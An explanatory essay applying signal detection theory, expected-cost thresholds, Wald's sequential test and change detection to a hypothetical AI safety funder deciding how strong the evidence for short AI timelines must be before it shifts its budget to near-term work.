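# Signal detection theory and the evidence threshold for acting on short AI timelines

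## Pivots, timeline evidence and the four possible outcomes

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the early 1950s for radar receivers and for people watching for faint lights, and researchers have since applied it to baggage screening, medical tests and memory. The theory separates how well the evidence distinguishes the two possible states of the world from how much evidence the decision-maker demands before saying yes. A simple count of right answers mixes the two together.

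People who work on AI safety face this kind of decision when they consider a pivot, which is a substantial shift of an actor's money, staff or research towards work that is useful only if advanced AI arrives soon. They disagree widely about "timelines", their estimates of how long AI will take to reach some advanced level of capability. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a funder of AI safety research spends most of its money on ten-year projects, namely doctoral programmes, a new institute and basic theory about how trained networks acquire goals. It is deciding whether to move half its budget to work that produces results within three years, such as ways of monitoring models that closely resemble today's. If advanced AI arrives soon, the ten-year projects will finish too late to help. If it arrives much later, a funder that pivoted will have given up a decade of cumulative research for tools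 that fit obsolete models.

### What counts as timeline evidence

Anything that bears on the arrival date can count as timeline evidence, but most of it is of three kinds. The first is capability trends, such as the growth across model generations in the length of programming tasks that AI agents finish without help. The second is forecasts, such as a survey that asks AI researchers in what year machines will outperform people at every task. The third is signs that AI is speeding up AI research, such as a laboratory's engineers leaving most of their experiments to AI agents. These kinds overlap because forecasters look at the trends before they answer, so a funder that treats all three as independent will count some evidence twice.

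In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by human researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) identify the automation of AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They say the laboratories can track it far more reliably than outsiders can. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much of the real work AI does. They want companies to start recording other data, such as how researchers divide their time.

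In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman (2025) compares the slowest path to advanced AI that he could argue for with the fastest he found credible, to identify evidence that would help tell them apart. Models keep getting better at self-contained maths and coding problems on both paths, so higher scores on such problems do little by themselves to separate the two. The gains spread to messy work with no clear right answer only on the fast path. The likelihood ratio quantifies how well a piece of evidence separates short timelines from long ones, by dividing its probability if timelines are short by its probability if they are long. When the ratio is 1, the funder should ignore the evidence, however striking it looks.

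### A capability and a date

A claim that timelines are short can be judged right or wrong only if it names a capability and a date. Here, timelines are short for the funder if AI systems can do all the research work of a leading AI laboratory, with no human researchers, before the end of 2031, and long otherwise. Three-year grants that start in January 2027 finish at the end of 2029, and ten-year grants finish at the end of 2036, so the date falls between the two.

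Suppose the funder pivots and the capability arrives in 2034. Measured against the funder's 2031 cutoff, the pivot was a false alarm, which is the term for pivoting when timelines are long. If the funder had written down 2036 instead, the same pivot would have been a hit. There is a case for the later date, because an arrival in 2034 would have overtaken the ten-year projects too. Arrival dates are continuous, so any cutoff will misdescribe some cases near it.

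Changing the capability can just as easily change whether timelines count as short. Newman defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. If AI runs the laboratories by 2031 but people still staff most hospitals and building sites, timelines are short by the funder's definition and long by Newman's. Even similar-sounding targets can have very different forecast dates. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task.

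Writers disagree about how precise the target should be. The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* says that terms such as AGI are vague or fail to capture what people care about, and suggests that forecasters consider specific capabilities, impacts or conditions for catastrophe instead. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, accepts some vagueness. His threshold is the point at which AI could change civilisation dramatically, for example because it could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong. One reader objected that people would argue for years about whether AI had passed that point. Ord replied that he wants to know when safety work must be finished, and that a crisp test would not tell him. If the test is whether AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, forecasters end up debating the hardest 1%, some of which may stay with people for reasons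 of legal responsibility.

For signal detection, the reader's objection is right in one respect, since nobody can call a pivot a hit or a false alarm without a state that someone can check. Ord's reply is still useful for choosing which checkable state to use. The automation of AI research is a reasonable choice for the funder because it is close to the deadline that matters, after which human researchers working at human speed may have little influence on what gets built.

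### The four outcomes

With the two states in place, the funder's choice can end in four ways.

| | The funder pivots | The funder stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines are short | Hit: the three-year work is ready in time | Miss: the ten-year projects are unfinished when the capability arrives |
| Timelines are long | False alarm: the quick work dates, and the slow research has lost years | Correct rejection: the ten-year projects run their course and bear fruit |

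The funder's payoff matrix assigns a value, positive or negative, to each of these four outcomes. These values are rarely symmetrical. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of an airport baggage screener, whose false alarm annoys a passenger but whose miss may let a bomb onto the plane. The funder's values are harder to determine. A miss could leave dangerous systems without safeguards, but a false alarm also does much more harm than it does in baggage screening, because some researchers who leave a closed programme do not return.

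A false alarm does not necessarily mean that the funder reasoned badly, because strong evidence for short timelines sometimes appears even when timelines are long. A hit or a miss is clear once the capability arrives, but a false alarm cannot be confirmed until the end of 2031, so a critic who calls the pivot a false alarm in 2028 is making a forecast.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Landy introduces the theory with the example of a person walking down a foggy street at night, who notices a sound like footsteps, a trace of perfume and a dim outline. The walker combines these cues into a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone else is there. The number tends to be high when a person is approaching and low when the street is empty, but it varies from night to night even when the facts are the same.

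The funder can likewise reduce its trends, forecasts and laboratory reports to a single score. We can imagine many worlds like this one, some with short timelines and some with long, each with a funder that does this. Scores are higher on average in the worlds with short timelines. But a funder in a world with long timelines can still get a high score, because a burst of impressive models can come just before a plateau, and a funder in a world with short timelines can get a low one if it happens to look during a quiet year. Plotted on one axis, the scores form two overlapping bell-shaped curves.

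Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the evidence is useless. The criterion is the point on the axis where the decision changes from staying put to pivoting. Sarma and colleagues urge planners to name concrete triggers for rethinking their assumptions, such as AI systems that complete multi-week software projects on their own. These triggers are similar to a criterion.

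Together, d′ and the criterion determine the error rates. The hit rate is the share of the short-timelines curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the long-timelines curve above it. The table gives both, along with the miss rate, for two values of d′. In the table, both curves are assumed to be normal and equally wide, and the criterion is either midway between their peaks or one standard deviation to either side of the midpoint.

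| Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Hit rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 93% | 7% | 69% |
| 1 | Midway | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | High | 31% | 69% | 7% |
| 2 | Low | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | Midway | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | High | 50% | 50% | 2% |

If the funder with a d′ of 2 and a criterion midway between the two curves becomes more worried about being late and lowers the criterion by one standard deviation, its misses fall from 16% to 2%, but its false alarms rise from 16% to 50%. Moving the criterion can't reduce both errors, because lowering it produces more false alarms and raising it produces more misses. Better evidence can reduce both. With the criterion midway, going from a d′ of 1 to a d′ of 2 cuts misses and false alarms from 31% to 16% each. The funder could increase d′ by finding indicators that differ more between the two states, or by measuring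 its current ones with less noise. The record-keeping that Chan and colleagues propose might reduce that noise.

It is easy to confuse a change of criterion with a change in sensitivity. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with a test of memory for faces. A balanced participant recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. An eager participant recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 50% of the new. Averaged over old and new faces, the balanced participant is right 84% of the time and the eager one 74%, which looks like a difference in memory. The formula for sensitivity is

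d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. For the balanced participant that is about 1 − (−1), or 2. For the eager one it is about 2 − 0, which is also 2. Their memories are equally good, and one of them simply says yes more readily. Two funders, one jumpy and one stolid, could differ in the same way while reading the evidence equally well.

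### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves and sensitivity stays fixed. If the criterion is so high that the funder never pivots, the funder is in the bottom left corner, with no hits or false alarms. Lowering the criterion moves the funder along the curve to the top right corner, where any evidence triggers a pivot and both rates are 100%. When d′ is 0, the curve is a straight diagonal between these corners, and as d′ grows it bows towards the top left. Landy shows that the area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen world with short timelines has a higher score than a randomly chosen world with long ones. That chance is about 76% for a d′ of 1 and 92% for a d′ of 2.

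Ashby and Wenger (2023) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory* that the slope of the curve at every point equals the likelihood ratio of the evidence at the criterion. The curve is steep near the bottom left, so a funder that relaxes its criterion slightly there gains many hits for few false alarms. Further along it flattens, until each extra hit brings a great many false alarms. Where the funder should stop depends on its payoff matrix and on the base rate, which is the probability of short timelines before the funder considers the evidence in question.

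Real evidence may not form two neat curves of equal width, and Wixted notes that experimental data often depart from that model. Landy explains that if scores vary more when the signal is present, a very low score can be evidence for the signal, as a very high one can. Similarly, an AI laboratory on the verge of automating its research might publish less, and outsiders would see an unusual silence. A funder that suspects this should ask how probable the silence is under each state, as well as how exciting the year's news has been.

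### Origin of the theory

Ashby and Wenger trace the terms "hit" and "false alarm" to the Second World War and to problems such as deciding whether to drop a depth charge on what might be an enemy submarine. A few years later, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) set out the general theory in *The theory of signal detectability*. They imagined an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must say whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They showed that the best receiver is one whose output is the likelihood ratio, under any of the definitions of "best" then in use. The observer answers yes when the output exceeds a chosen operating level, or criterion. The observer must set this level by considering the prior probabilities, the relative importance of the errors and the tolerable false-alarm rate, because the mathematics alone does not determine it.

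Peterson and Birdsall worked in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where their colleague Spike Tanner applied the idea to human perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). Psychologists had long assumed that the senses have a fixed threshold, below which a light goes unseen. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) treated a person looking for a faint light as making a decision. In a companion paper, *The human use of information*, they reported that the proportion of lights people detected depended on their false-alarm rate, and that people tended towards the behaviour that maximises expected gain, so the threshold was at least partly a choice. Green and Swets (1966) brought this work together in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which became the classic textbook.

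Tanner's observers faced a long series of trials, and the experimenters knew which ones contained a light. Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, says the theory can measure sensitivity only if someone can compare the response with the actual presence or absence of the target. The funder will be able to make that comparison once, by the end of 2031 at the latest, and one outcome does not give a hit rate. A string of successes would not measure sensitivity either if they all came from one state. Wixted gives the example of a person who says "old" to 25 old faces out of 25 in a memory test. That person may have an excellent memory or none at all, and only their responses to new faces can show which. Similarly, the sensitivity of an adviser who correctly predicted every recent advance in AI is unknown until someone checks what that adviser said about the advances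 that never came.

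## How costs and prior odds fix the best threshold

If the funder knows its payoff matrix, the base rate of short timelines and the sensitivity of its evidence, it can calculate the best criterion, which is the one with the lowest expected cost. Expected cost is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Landy describes the expected value of a response as its average over many repetitions of the same trial, and the funder can take the same average over the worlds it considers possible. No real funder knows these inputs exactly, but the rule is easiest to derive by assuming that one does.

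### The threshold probability

After weighing all its evidence, the funder assigns some probability, P, to short timelines. If it pivots, the result is a hit with probability P and a false alarm with probability 1 − P. If it stays put, the result is a miss with probability P and a correct rejection with probability 1 − P. The two expected costs are therefore

pivoting: P × cost of a hit + (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

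staying put: P × cost of a miss + (1 − P) × cost of a correct rejection.

Pivoting is cheaper when the first sum is smaller than the second. Collecting the terms for each state on its own side gives

P × (miss − hit) > (1 − P) × (false alarm − correct rejection),

where each name stands for the cost of that outcome. The bracket on the left is the harm that a pivot prevents if timelines are short, and the bracket on the right is the harm that it does if they are long. The cost ratio, k, is the first bracket divided by the second, so the inequality simplifies to

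P / (1 − P) > 1 / k,

which is the same as P > 1 / (1 + k). The right-hand side is the threshold probability, p*. If the two errors are equally costly, k is 1 and p* is 50%, so the funder should pivot when short timelines are more likely than not. If k is 5, p* is one in six, or about 17%. If k is 99, p* is 1%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for machine-learning systems that sort cases into two classes. His formula divides the extra cost of a false alarm by the sum of the extra costs of the two errors, which equals 1/(1 + k). He points out that it can be right to act as if one class were true even when the other is more probable. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his illustration, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one,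 because the customer is annoyed. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole sum if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. For a payment of $1,000, k is 1,020 ÷ 40, or about 25, and the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above 4%. For a payment of $20, k is about 2 and the threshold is 34%.

The bank needs a different threshold for each size of payment, even though it uses the same fraud detector for all of them. A funder may likewise have a higher threshold for moving half its budget than for moving a tenth, because the first grants it cuts may be ones it values little.

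### What makes a payoff matrix reasonable

The formula works only if the wrong decision costs more than the right one in each state. Elkan calls these the "reasonableness" conditions. For the funder, a false alarm must cost more than a correct rejection, and a miss must cost more than a hit.

Either condition can fail. If the three-year work were just as valuable as the ten-year projects even if timelines were long, a false alarm would cost nothing extra, and the funder should pivot whatever the evidence. If grants took so long to arrange that the quick work was never ready by 2031, a miss would cost no more than a hit, and the funder should stay put however likely short timelines were. In both cases, one option costs at least as much as the other whether timelines are short or long, and Elkan says it is best never to choose that option. Two people who disagree about timelines would then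 have no reason to settle the question before acting.

Elkan leaves the case where both conditions fail for the reader to work out. The inequality reverses, so the funder should pivot only when short timelines are improbable. This most likely means someone has filled in the table backwards.

Elkan also shows that the best decision stays the same if we add a constant to all four costs or multiply them all by a positive number. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that we can add a constant to just the two costs in a single state without changing the decision. This is because costs enter the inequality above only as differences within a state.

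However bad short timelines would be, they justify a pivot only to the extent that the pivot makes them less bad. Suppose that short timelines would be dreadful even for a well-prepared world, so that a hit costs 100 and a miss costs 105, while a correct rejection costs 0 and a false alarm costs 1. Then k is 5 and the threshold is 17%. Comparing the miss directly with the false alarm would give a ratio of 105 and a threshold of just under 1%, but 100 of those 105 units are lost whether or not the funder pivots.

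Elkan warns that it is easy to measure different costs from different baselines. In his example, a cost table that accompanies a set of German loan applications assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But a bank that turns someone away has the same cash flow whether or not that person would have repaid, so the two costs of refusal should be equal. The 1 is a forgone profit, which should be entered instead as a gain from lending to someone who repays. Because of this mistake, the table implies that a bank that made each of the four possible decisions once would end up 6 units poorer than a bank that made four good loans, when the true difference is 8.

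By Ling and Sheng's result, the faulty table still leads to the right decisions, because its differences, 5 for defaulters and 1 for good customers, are the same as in the corrected table. A baseline error matters when it changes one of those differences. The funder would make such an error if it counted all its spending on quick work as the cost of a false alarm, even though it would otherwise have spent the same money on slow work. The extra cost of a false alarm is only the difference between what quick work and slow work are worth in a world with long timelines.

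### How strong the evidence must be

The threshold p* applies to the funder's probability after all the evidence. The base rate comes in when we ask how strong the evidence itself must be. By Bayes' rule, the odds on short timelines after a piece of evidence are the odds before it multiplied by its likelihood ratio. The funder should pivot when the resulting odds exceed 1/k, which means when

likelihood ratio > β* = (prior odds against short timelines) / k.

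The prior odds against short timelines are the prior probability of long timelines divided by the prior probability of short ones. A 20% prior on short timelines gives odds of 4 to 1 against them, and dividing those odds by a k of 5 gives a β* of 0.8.

The two rules always agree. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 turns odds of 1 to 4 on short timelines into odds of 1 to 5, or a probability of one in six, which is p* when k is 5. The prior appears in β* but not in p* because P already includes it. If a funder's P is above p* but it still holds back because short timelines seemed unlikely to begin with, it is counting its prior twice.

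The funder can use the same arithmetic to adapt a probability from someone with a different prior. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a classifier's probabilities when the base rate changes, provided the distribution of evidence within each state stays the same. For example, an adviser who started the year at 40% might read the latest reports and move to 60%. The adviser's odds have risen from 2:3 to 3:2, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Applied to the funder's prior of 20%, that ratio gives a probability of 36%, which is enough for a pivot if k is 5 but not if k is 1.

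Since β* depends only on the prior odds divided by k, a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Ling and Sheng call priors and costs interchangeable for this reason, and *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that in the two-state case they reduce to a single number. A funder with a prior of 20% and a k of 5 has the same β* as one with a prior of 50% and a k of 1.25. If their evidence is equally sensitive, they will pivot on the same news. An outsider could not tell from their behaviour which of them expects short timelines and which mainly fears being late.

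Costs and prior odds often move the best threshold in opposite directions. For Landy's baggage screener, the cost of a miss favours a low criterion, but the rarity of bombs favours a high one. Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, observe that if one class outnumbers the other by 100 to 1, only a cost ratio of similar size will offset the imbalance.

A funder can't avoid these judgements by asking only which state makes the evidence more probable. That rule sets β* to 1, which is best only if k equals the prior odds against short timelines. With a 20% prior on short timelines, a funder using the rule would be treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm without having decided to. Asking instead which state is more probable after the evidence assumes that k is 1.

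### The criterion on the evidence axis

To turn β* into a criterion, we need to know how the likelihood ratio varies with the funder's score. Let the two curves be normal and equally wide, and measure the score, x, in standard deviations from the peak of the long-timelines curve. The peak of the short-timelines curve is then at d′. Dividing the height of the second curve by the height of the first gives

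likelihood ratio at x = e^(d′x − d′²/2).

The ratio rises steadily with x, so a minimum likelihood ratio is the same thing as a minimum score. Setting the ratio equal to β* and taking logarithms gives ln(β*) = d′x* − d′²/2, and therefore

x* = ln(β*)/d′ + d′/2.

The second term, d′/2, is the midpoint between the peaks. The first term moves the criterion above the midpoint if β* is above 1 and below it if β* is below 1. Landy notes that priors and payoffs have additive effects on x*, because ln(β*) is the logarithm of the prior odds against minus the logarithm of k. The slope of the ROC curve at any point is the likelihood ratio at the corresponding criterion, so the funder should choose the point where the slope is β*.

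### The funder's numbers

Suppose the funder has a prior of 20% and evidence with a d′ of 1. A false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss costs 5, so k is 5, and the two right decisions cost nothing. Then β* is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, and its logarithm is about −0.22. Adding the midpoint of 0.5 gives an x* of about 0.28. At that criterion the hit rate is 77% and the false-alarm rate is 39%.

Misses add 0.2 × 0.235 × 5 = 0.235 to the expected cost and false alarms add 0.8 × 0.391 × 1 = 0.313, for a total of about 0.55. Always pivoting would cost 0.80, since it is a false alarm in 80% of worlds, and never pivoting would cost 0.2 × 5 = 1.00. By using the evidence, the funder cuts the expected cost by nearly a third compared with always pivoting, the best policy that ignores it.

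The funder's prior of 20% is already above its threshold of 17%, so it would pivot without any evidence, and only evidence against short timelines can change its decision. Requiring strong evidence before pivoting would put the burden of proof on the wrong side. For example, if the funder waited for a score so high that only 5% of worlds with long timelines would produce it, much as scientists often require a 5% significance level, it would catch only 26% of the cases in which timelines are short. Its expected cost would be 0.78, hardly better than always pivoting.

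The best rule is right only 64% of the time, and about two-thirds of the pivots it recommends are false alarms. A funder that never pivoted would be right 80% of the time but incur almost twice the cost. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, found a milder conflict between accuracy and payoff in a simulated task where false alarms were penalized more than misses. The most accurate criterion was right 84% of the time and earned an average of 7.1 points, while the criterion that earned the most, 7.5 points, was right 82% of the time. Judging the funder by its share of correct calls will therefore push it towards the wrong criterion.

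The table compares this case with three others. The prior is 20% throughout, and a false alarm always costs 1.

| k | d′ | β* | x* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected cost | Best policy without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 77% | 39% | 0.55 | Always pivot: 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.89 | 19% | 3% | 0.19 | Never pivot: 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.59 | 81% | 72% | 0.76 | Always pivot: 0.80 |
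| 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.77 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.20 | Never pivot: 0.20 |

With a d′ of 1, the funder pivots in 39% of worlds with long timelines when k is 5, but in only 3% when k is 1, even though its evidence and beliefs are the same. Two organisations could therefore read the same reports, agree on the probability of short timelines and still be right to make opposite decisions.

### Why weak evidence leaves the decision to costs and priors

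When d′ falls to 0.3 and k stays at 5, the criterion drops below the peaks of both curves. The funder then usually pivots whether timelines are short or long, and its expected cost is 0.76, only about 4% less than if it ignored the evidence and always pivoted. With the same d′ and a k of 1, it would pivot only on a score nearly five standard deviations above the average for long timelines, which would occur about four times in a million even if timelines were short.

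The reason is that weak evidence rarely produces a likelihood ratio far from 1. With a d′ of 0.3, 95% of the scores in worlds with long timelines have likelihood ratios between about 0.5 and 1.7. Almost no scores reach a β* of 4, and most exceed a β* of 0.8. As d′ approaches 0, every likelihood ratio approaches 1, so the funder should pivot if β* is below 1 and stay put if it is above. This means the funder should pivot if k is greater than the prior odds against short timelines. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) applies this result to the regulation of AI.

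Worse evidence calls for a more extreme criterion. Lynn and Barrett compare this to crossing a cluttered room barefoot. People walk more slowly in dim light, even though there are just as many objects on the floor and stepping on one hurts just as much. They can no longer tell an object from bare floor, so they treat more of the floor as though something were there. In one of Lynn and Barrett's models, β* stays at 4, and the best criterion moves from 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations above the midpoint when d′ falls from 2.0 to 1.1. A funder that learns its indicators are unreliable could be following the same logic if it becomes more reluctant to pivot when its β* is above 1, or more eager when its β* is below 1.

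Even good evidence adds little when β* is far from 1. Drummond and Holte calculated the lowest achievable cost for pairs of normal curves at three separations, equivalent to d′ values of about 0.5, 1.3 and 2.6. At the two smaller separations, the best rule did almost no better than a fixed policy once the balance of costs and priors reached about 20 to 1. At the largest separation, the evidence removed 80% of the cost when β* was 1, half of it when the balance was about 10 to 1, and a quarter at about 50 to 1.

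They also found that the shape of the curves matters. If the curves have fatter tails than normal curves, extreme scores are common in both states and therefore less informative. With one fat-tailed shape, evidence that was wrong only 20% of the time in the balanced case had no value at about 8 to 1. Timeline evidence may have fat tails, since one surprising model can raise many indicators at once. If so, the figures in the table overstate how well the funder can do.

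Ferrer recommends dividing a system's expected cost by the cost of the best fixed policy. If the result is above 1, the decision-maker would do better to ignore the system. If the funder uses the best criterion, its result is 0.68 with a d′ of 1 and a k of 5, and 0.96 with a d′ of 0.3. If it waited for the 5% significance level with a d′ of 0.3, its result would be about 1.19, so it would make worse decisions than if it had collected no evidence.

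### "A miss is worse, so act early"

People who favour an early pivot can argue that being late would be far worse than being early. This is a sound reason to lower the criterion, because a higher k reduces β* whatever the prior. But whether the funder should pivot now also depends on the prior and the evidence.

For a funder with a k of 5 and a prior of 10% instead of 20%, the odds against short timelines are 9 to 1, so β* is 1.8. The expected cost is 0.90 for always pivoting and 0.50 for never pivoting. If d′ is 0.3, the best rule pivots in about 4% of worlds with short timelines and 2% of worlds with long ones, and it barely improves on never pivoting. The funder should therefore stay put in nearly every case, even though it considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm.

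So the slogan fails when the prior odds against short timelines exceed k and the evidence is weak. Better evidence can justify a pivot, but only when it favours short timelines. With a d′ of 1, this funder should pivot in 47% of cases where timelines are short and 14% of cases where they are long. With a d′ of 2, the figures are 76% and 10%.

Anyone who thinks the slogan settles the matter is therefore assuming something about the prior. If k is 5, they are assuming that short timelines were at least 17% likely before the new evidence came in. If the prior is 1%, a miss would have to be more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm for the slogan to hold. The opposite slogan, that a funder should wait for good evidence before doing anything drastic, also depends on an assumption about the prior. It fails when k exceeds the prior odds against short timelines and the evidence is weak, as in the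 original case with a prior of 20%.

### When more evidence is worth its price

The funder could also pay for better evidence before it decides, just as a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two threshold probabilities of disease for the doctor's choice. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision often enough to justify its risks and costs.

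Suppose that a study of timelines would cost the funder 0.05 units, or a twentieth of the cost of a false alarm, and that k is 5. A study with a d′ of 1 would be worth its price for any prior between about 7% and 41%, but one with a d′ of 0.3 would be worth it only for priors between about 15% and 19%. At the funder's prior of 20%, just above the narrower range, the weaker study would save 0.035 units and cost 0.05, so the funder should pivot without commissioning it.

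## Deciding when evidence keeps arriving and action takes time

The threshold probability p* = 1/(1 + k) suits a funder that looks at its evidence once, chooses between two actions and faces one of two states. Real funders can look again next quarter, and they can put off the decision, which is a third action. The capability they worry about could arrive in any year. A pivot takes time to have any effect, so they have to decide before the danger is close.

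### Repeated looks and Wald's test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for evidence that arrives piece by piece, the sequential probability ratio test. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios of the pieces together as they come in and compares the running product with two boundaries. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, give Wald's formulas for them. If α is the false-alarm rate that the observer will tolerate and β is the miss rate, then

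upper boundary = (1 − β) / α

lower boundary = β / (1 − α).

A funder that accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 10% should pivot when the product of the likelihood ratios reaches 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, dismiss short timelines when it falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125, and otherwise wait. If the news from three successive quarters had likelihood ratios of 1.5, 2 and 1.5, the product would reach 4.5. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of news adds information that the earlier pieces didn't contain.

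The error rates apply to the whole process, however many times the funder checks the evidence. A funder that instead judged each year's news separately, with a 20% false-alarm rate each time, would have a 67% chance of at least one false alarm in five years if timelines were in fact long.

With a prior of 20%, the two boundaries correspond to probabilities of 53% and 3%. A funder with a k of 5 that had to choose at once would pivot at anything above 17%. Under Wald's test, the same funder would wait instead of pivoting at probabilities between 17% and 53%, which makes sense only if delay does little harm. The formulas for the boundaries include the two error rates but not the harm from delay. If each further look added to the loss, the best boundaries would lie closer to 17%, one on either side, because that is where the two actions have the same expected loss and more evidence is most useful.

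Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whichever state is true. In a coin-tossing example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280 to tell a fair coin from a biased one, while a version of Wald's test needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it has the expected bias. If the bias is smaller than expected, with heads 55% of the time, the average rises to about 235. An arrival in 2032 or 2033 could similarly increase the number of observations the funder needs, since the evidence would not clearly favor either short or long timelines.

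*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates the saving for evidence that accumulates continuously. When the two error rates are equal, the sequential test reduces the average amount of evidence needed by between 36% and 75%. The saving is 41% when both rates are 20% and 46% when both are 10%. When the rates are unequal and both very small, the saving can almost vanish in the state where the test takes longer to reach a decision.

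Even the best test can be too slow. If each quarter's news has a d′ of 0.3, the funder's test takes about 25 quarters on average when timelines are short and 30 when they are long, compared with 50 for a test of fixed length. If timelines are short, a test started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish in early 2033 on average, after the funder's cutoff. The time needed is inversely proportional to the square of d′, so doubling d′ would make the test take about a fourth as long.

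The boundary formulas are also only approximate, because a single piece of evidence can carry the product past a boundary. One surprising model release might raise it from 3 to 12, well past 4.5. Fischer and Ramdas explain that this overshoot can push one of the two error rates above its target, though the sum of the rates stays within the sum of the targets. For the funder, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 22% or the miss rate as high as 12.5%. Boundaries of 1/α and β, here 5 and 0.1, keep both rates within their targets but usually require more evidence.

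A funder can also drop the lower boundary and never permanently dismiss short timelines. If it pivots only when the product of its likelihood ratios reaches 5, its false-alarm rate stays at or below 20% however long it watches, provided the ratios are right. This is a serious caveat for timeline evidence, because nobody has observed many worlds from which to estimate the ratios.

### When time to decide runs out

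Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added a deadline that the observer cannot predict exactly. For each moment, they compared the expected loss from deciding at once with the expected loss from looking again. For a large class of deadlines, the two decision boundaries move towards each other and eventually meet. This result holds if the penalty for missing the deadline is at least half the penalty for a wrong decision. If the penalty is smaller, an observer who is very unsure may prefer to let the time run out.

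Frazier and Yu treated both errors as equally bad, so their boundaries narrow to 50%. For a funder with a k of 5, the boundaries would narrow to 17%, and the single-look rule would apply again at the deadline. Work that takes three years must start by the end of 2028 to be ready by the end of 2031. A funder that puts short timelines at 20% might therefore be right to wait now and pivot two years later, even if its probability hasn't changed.

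In the funder's case the deadline also depends on which state is true, since short timelines leave less time to act. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem of this form. A company interviews a job applicant of uncertain ability, and a strong applicant tends to accept another offer sooner than a weak one. The company can hire at any moment but gains nothing by rejecting the applicant early, because it can go on interviewing. The best policy therefore has a single boundary, which moves over time. The company hires once its probability that the applicant is strong reaches that boundary.

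A pivot resembles the hiring decision, since a funder that stays put this year can still pivot next year. The funder has little reason to formally rule out short timelines unless watching the evidence is expensive. But the boundary does not necessarily fall steadily over time. Campbell and colleagues found that its shape depends on how quickly the opportunity disappears in each state, and they could not even prove that, in general, it moves without jumps.

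### Detecting a change

Wald's test assumes that timelines are either short or long from the start, and that every observation is evidence about which is true. Some of the evidence may not fit this assumption. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research in 2028, indicators from 2027 may show no sign of it, and averaging the two years would weaken the signal.

Engineers studied this problem for factory machines that develop faults. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) describe how early control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits, so they were slow to detect small changes. In 1954, Page proposed accumulating the evidence instead. In his cumulative-sum (CuSum) procedure, the observer adds up log-likelihood ratios, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises the alarm when the total passes a limit. The resets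 prevent years of uneventful data from hiding a recent change.

Shiryaev's method, from the early 1960s, also uses a prior. The observer assumes that the change has a fixed chance of happening in each period, updates the probability that it has already happened, and raises the alarm when that probability passes a threshold. Under these assumptions, no other method has a shorter average delay for the same chance of a false alarm, meaning an alarm before the change.

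Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the method for a change that has a 1% chance of happening in each period and then shifts each observation by one standard deviation (a d′ of 1).

| Chance of a false alarm | Average delay, in observations |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6.9 |
| 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.056% | 18.6 |

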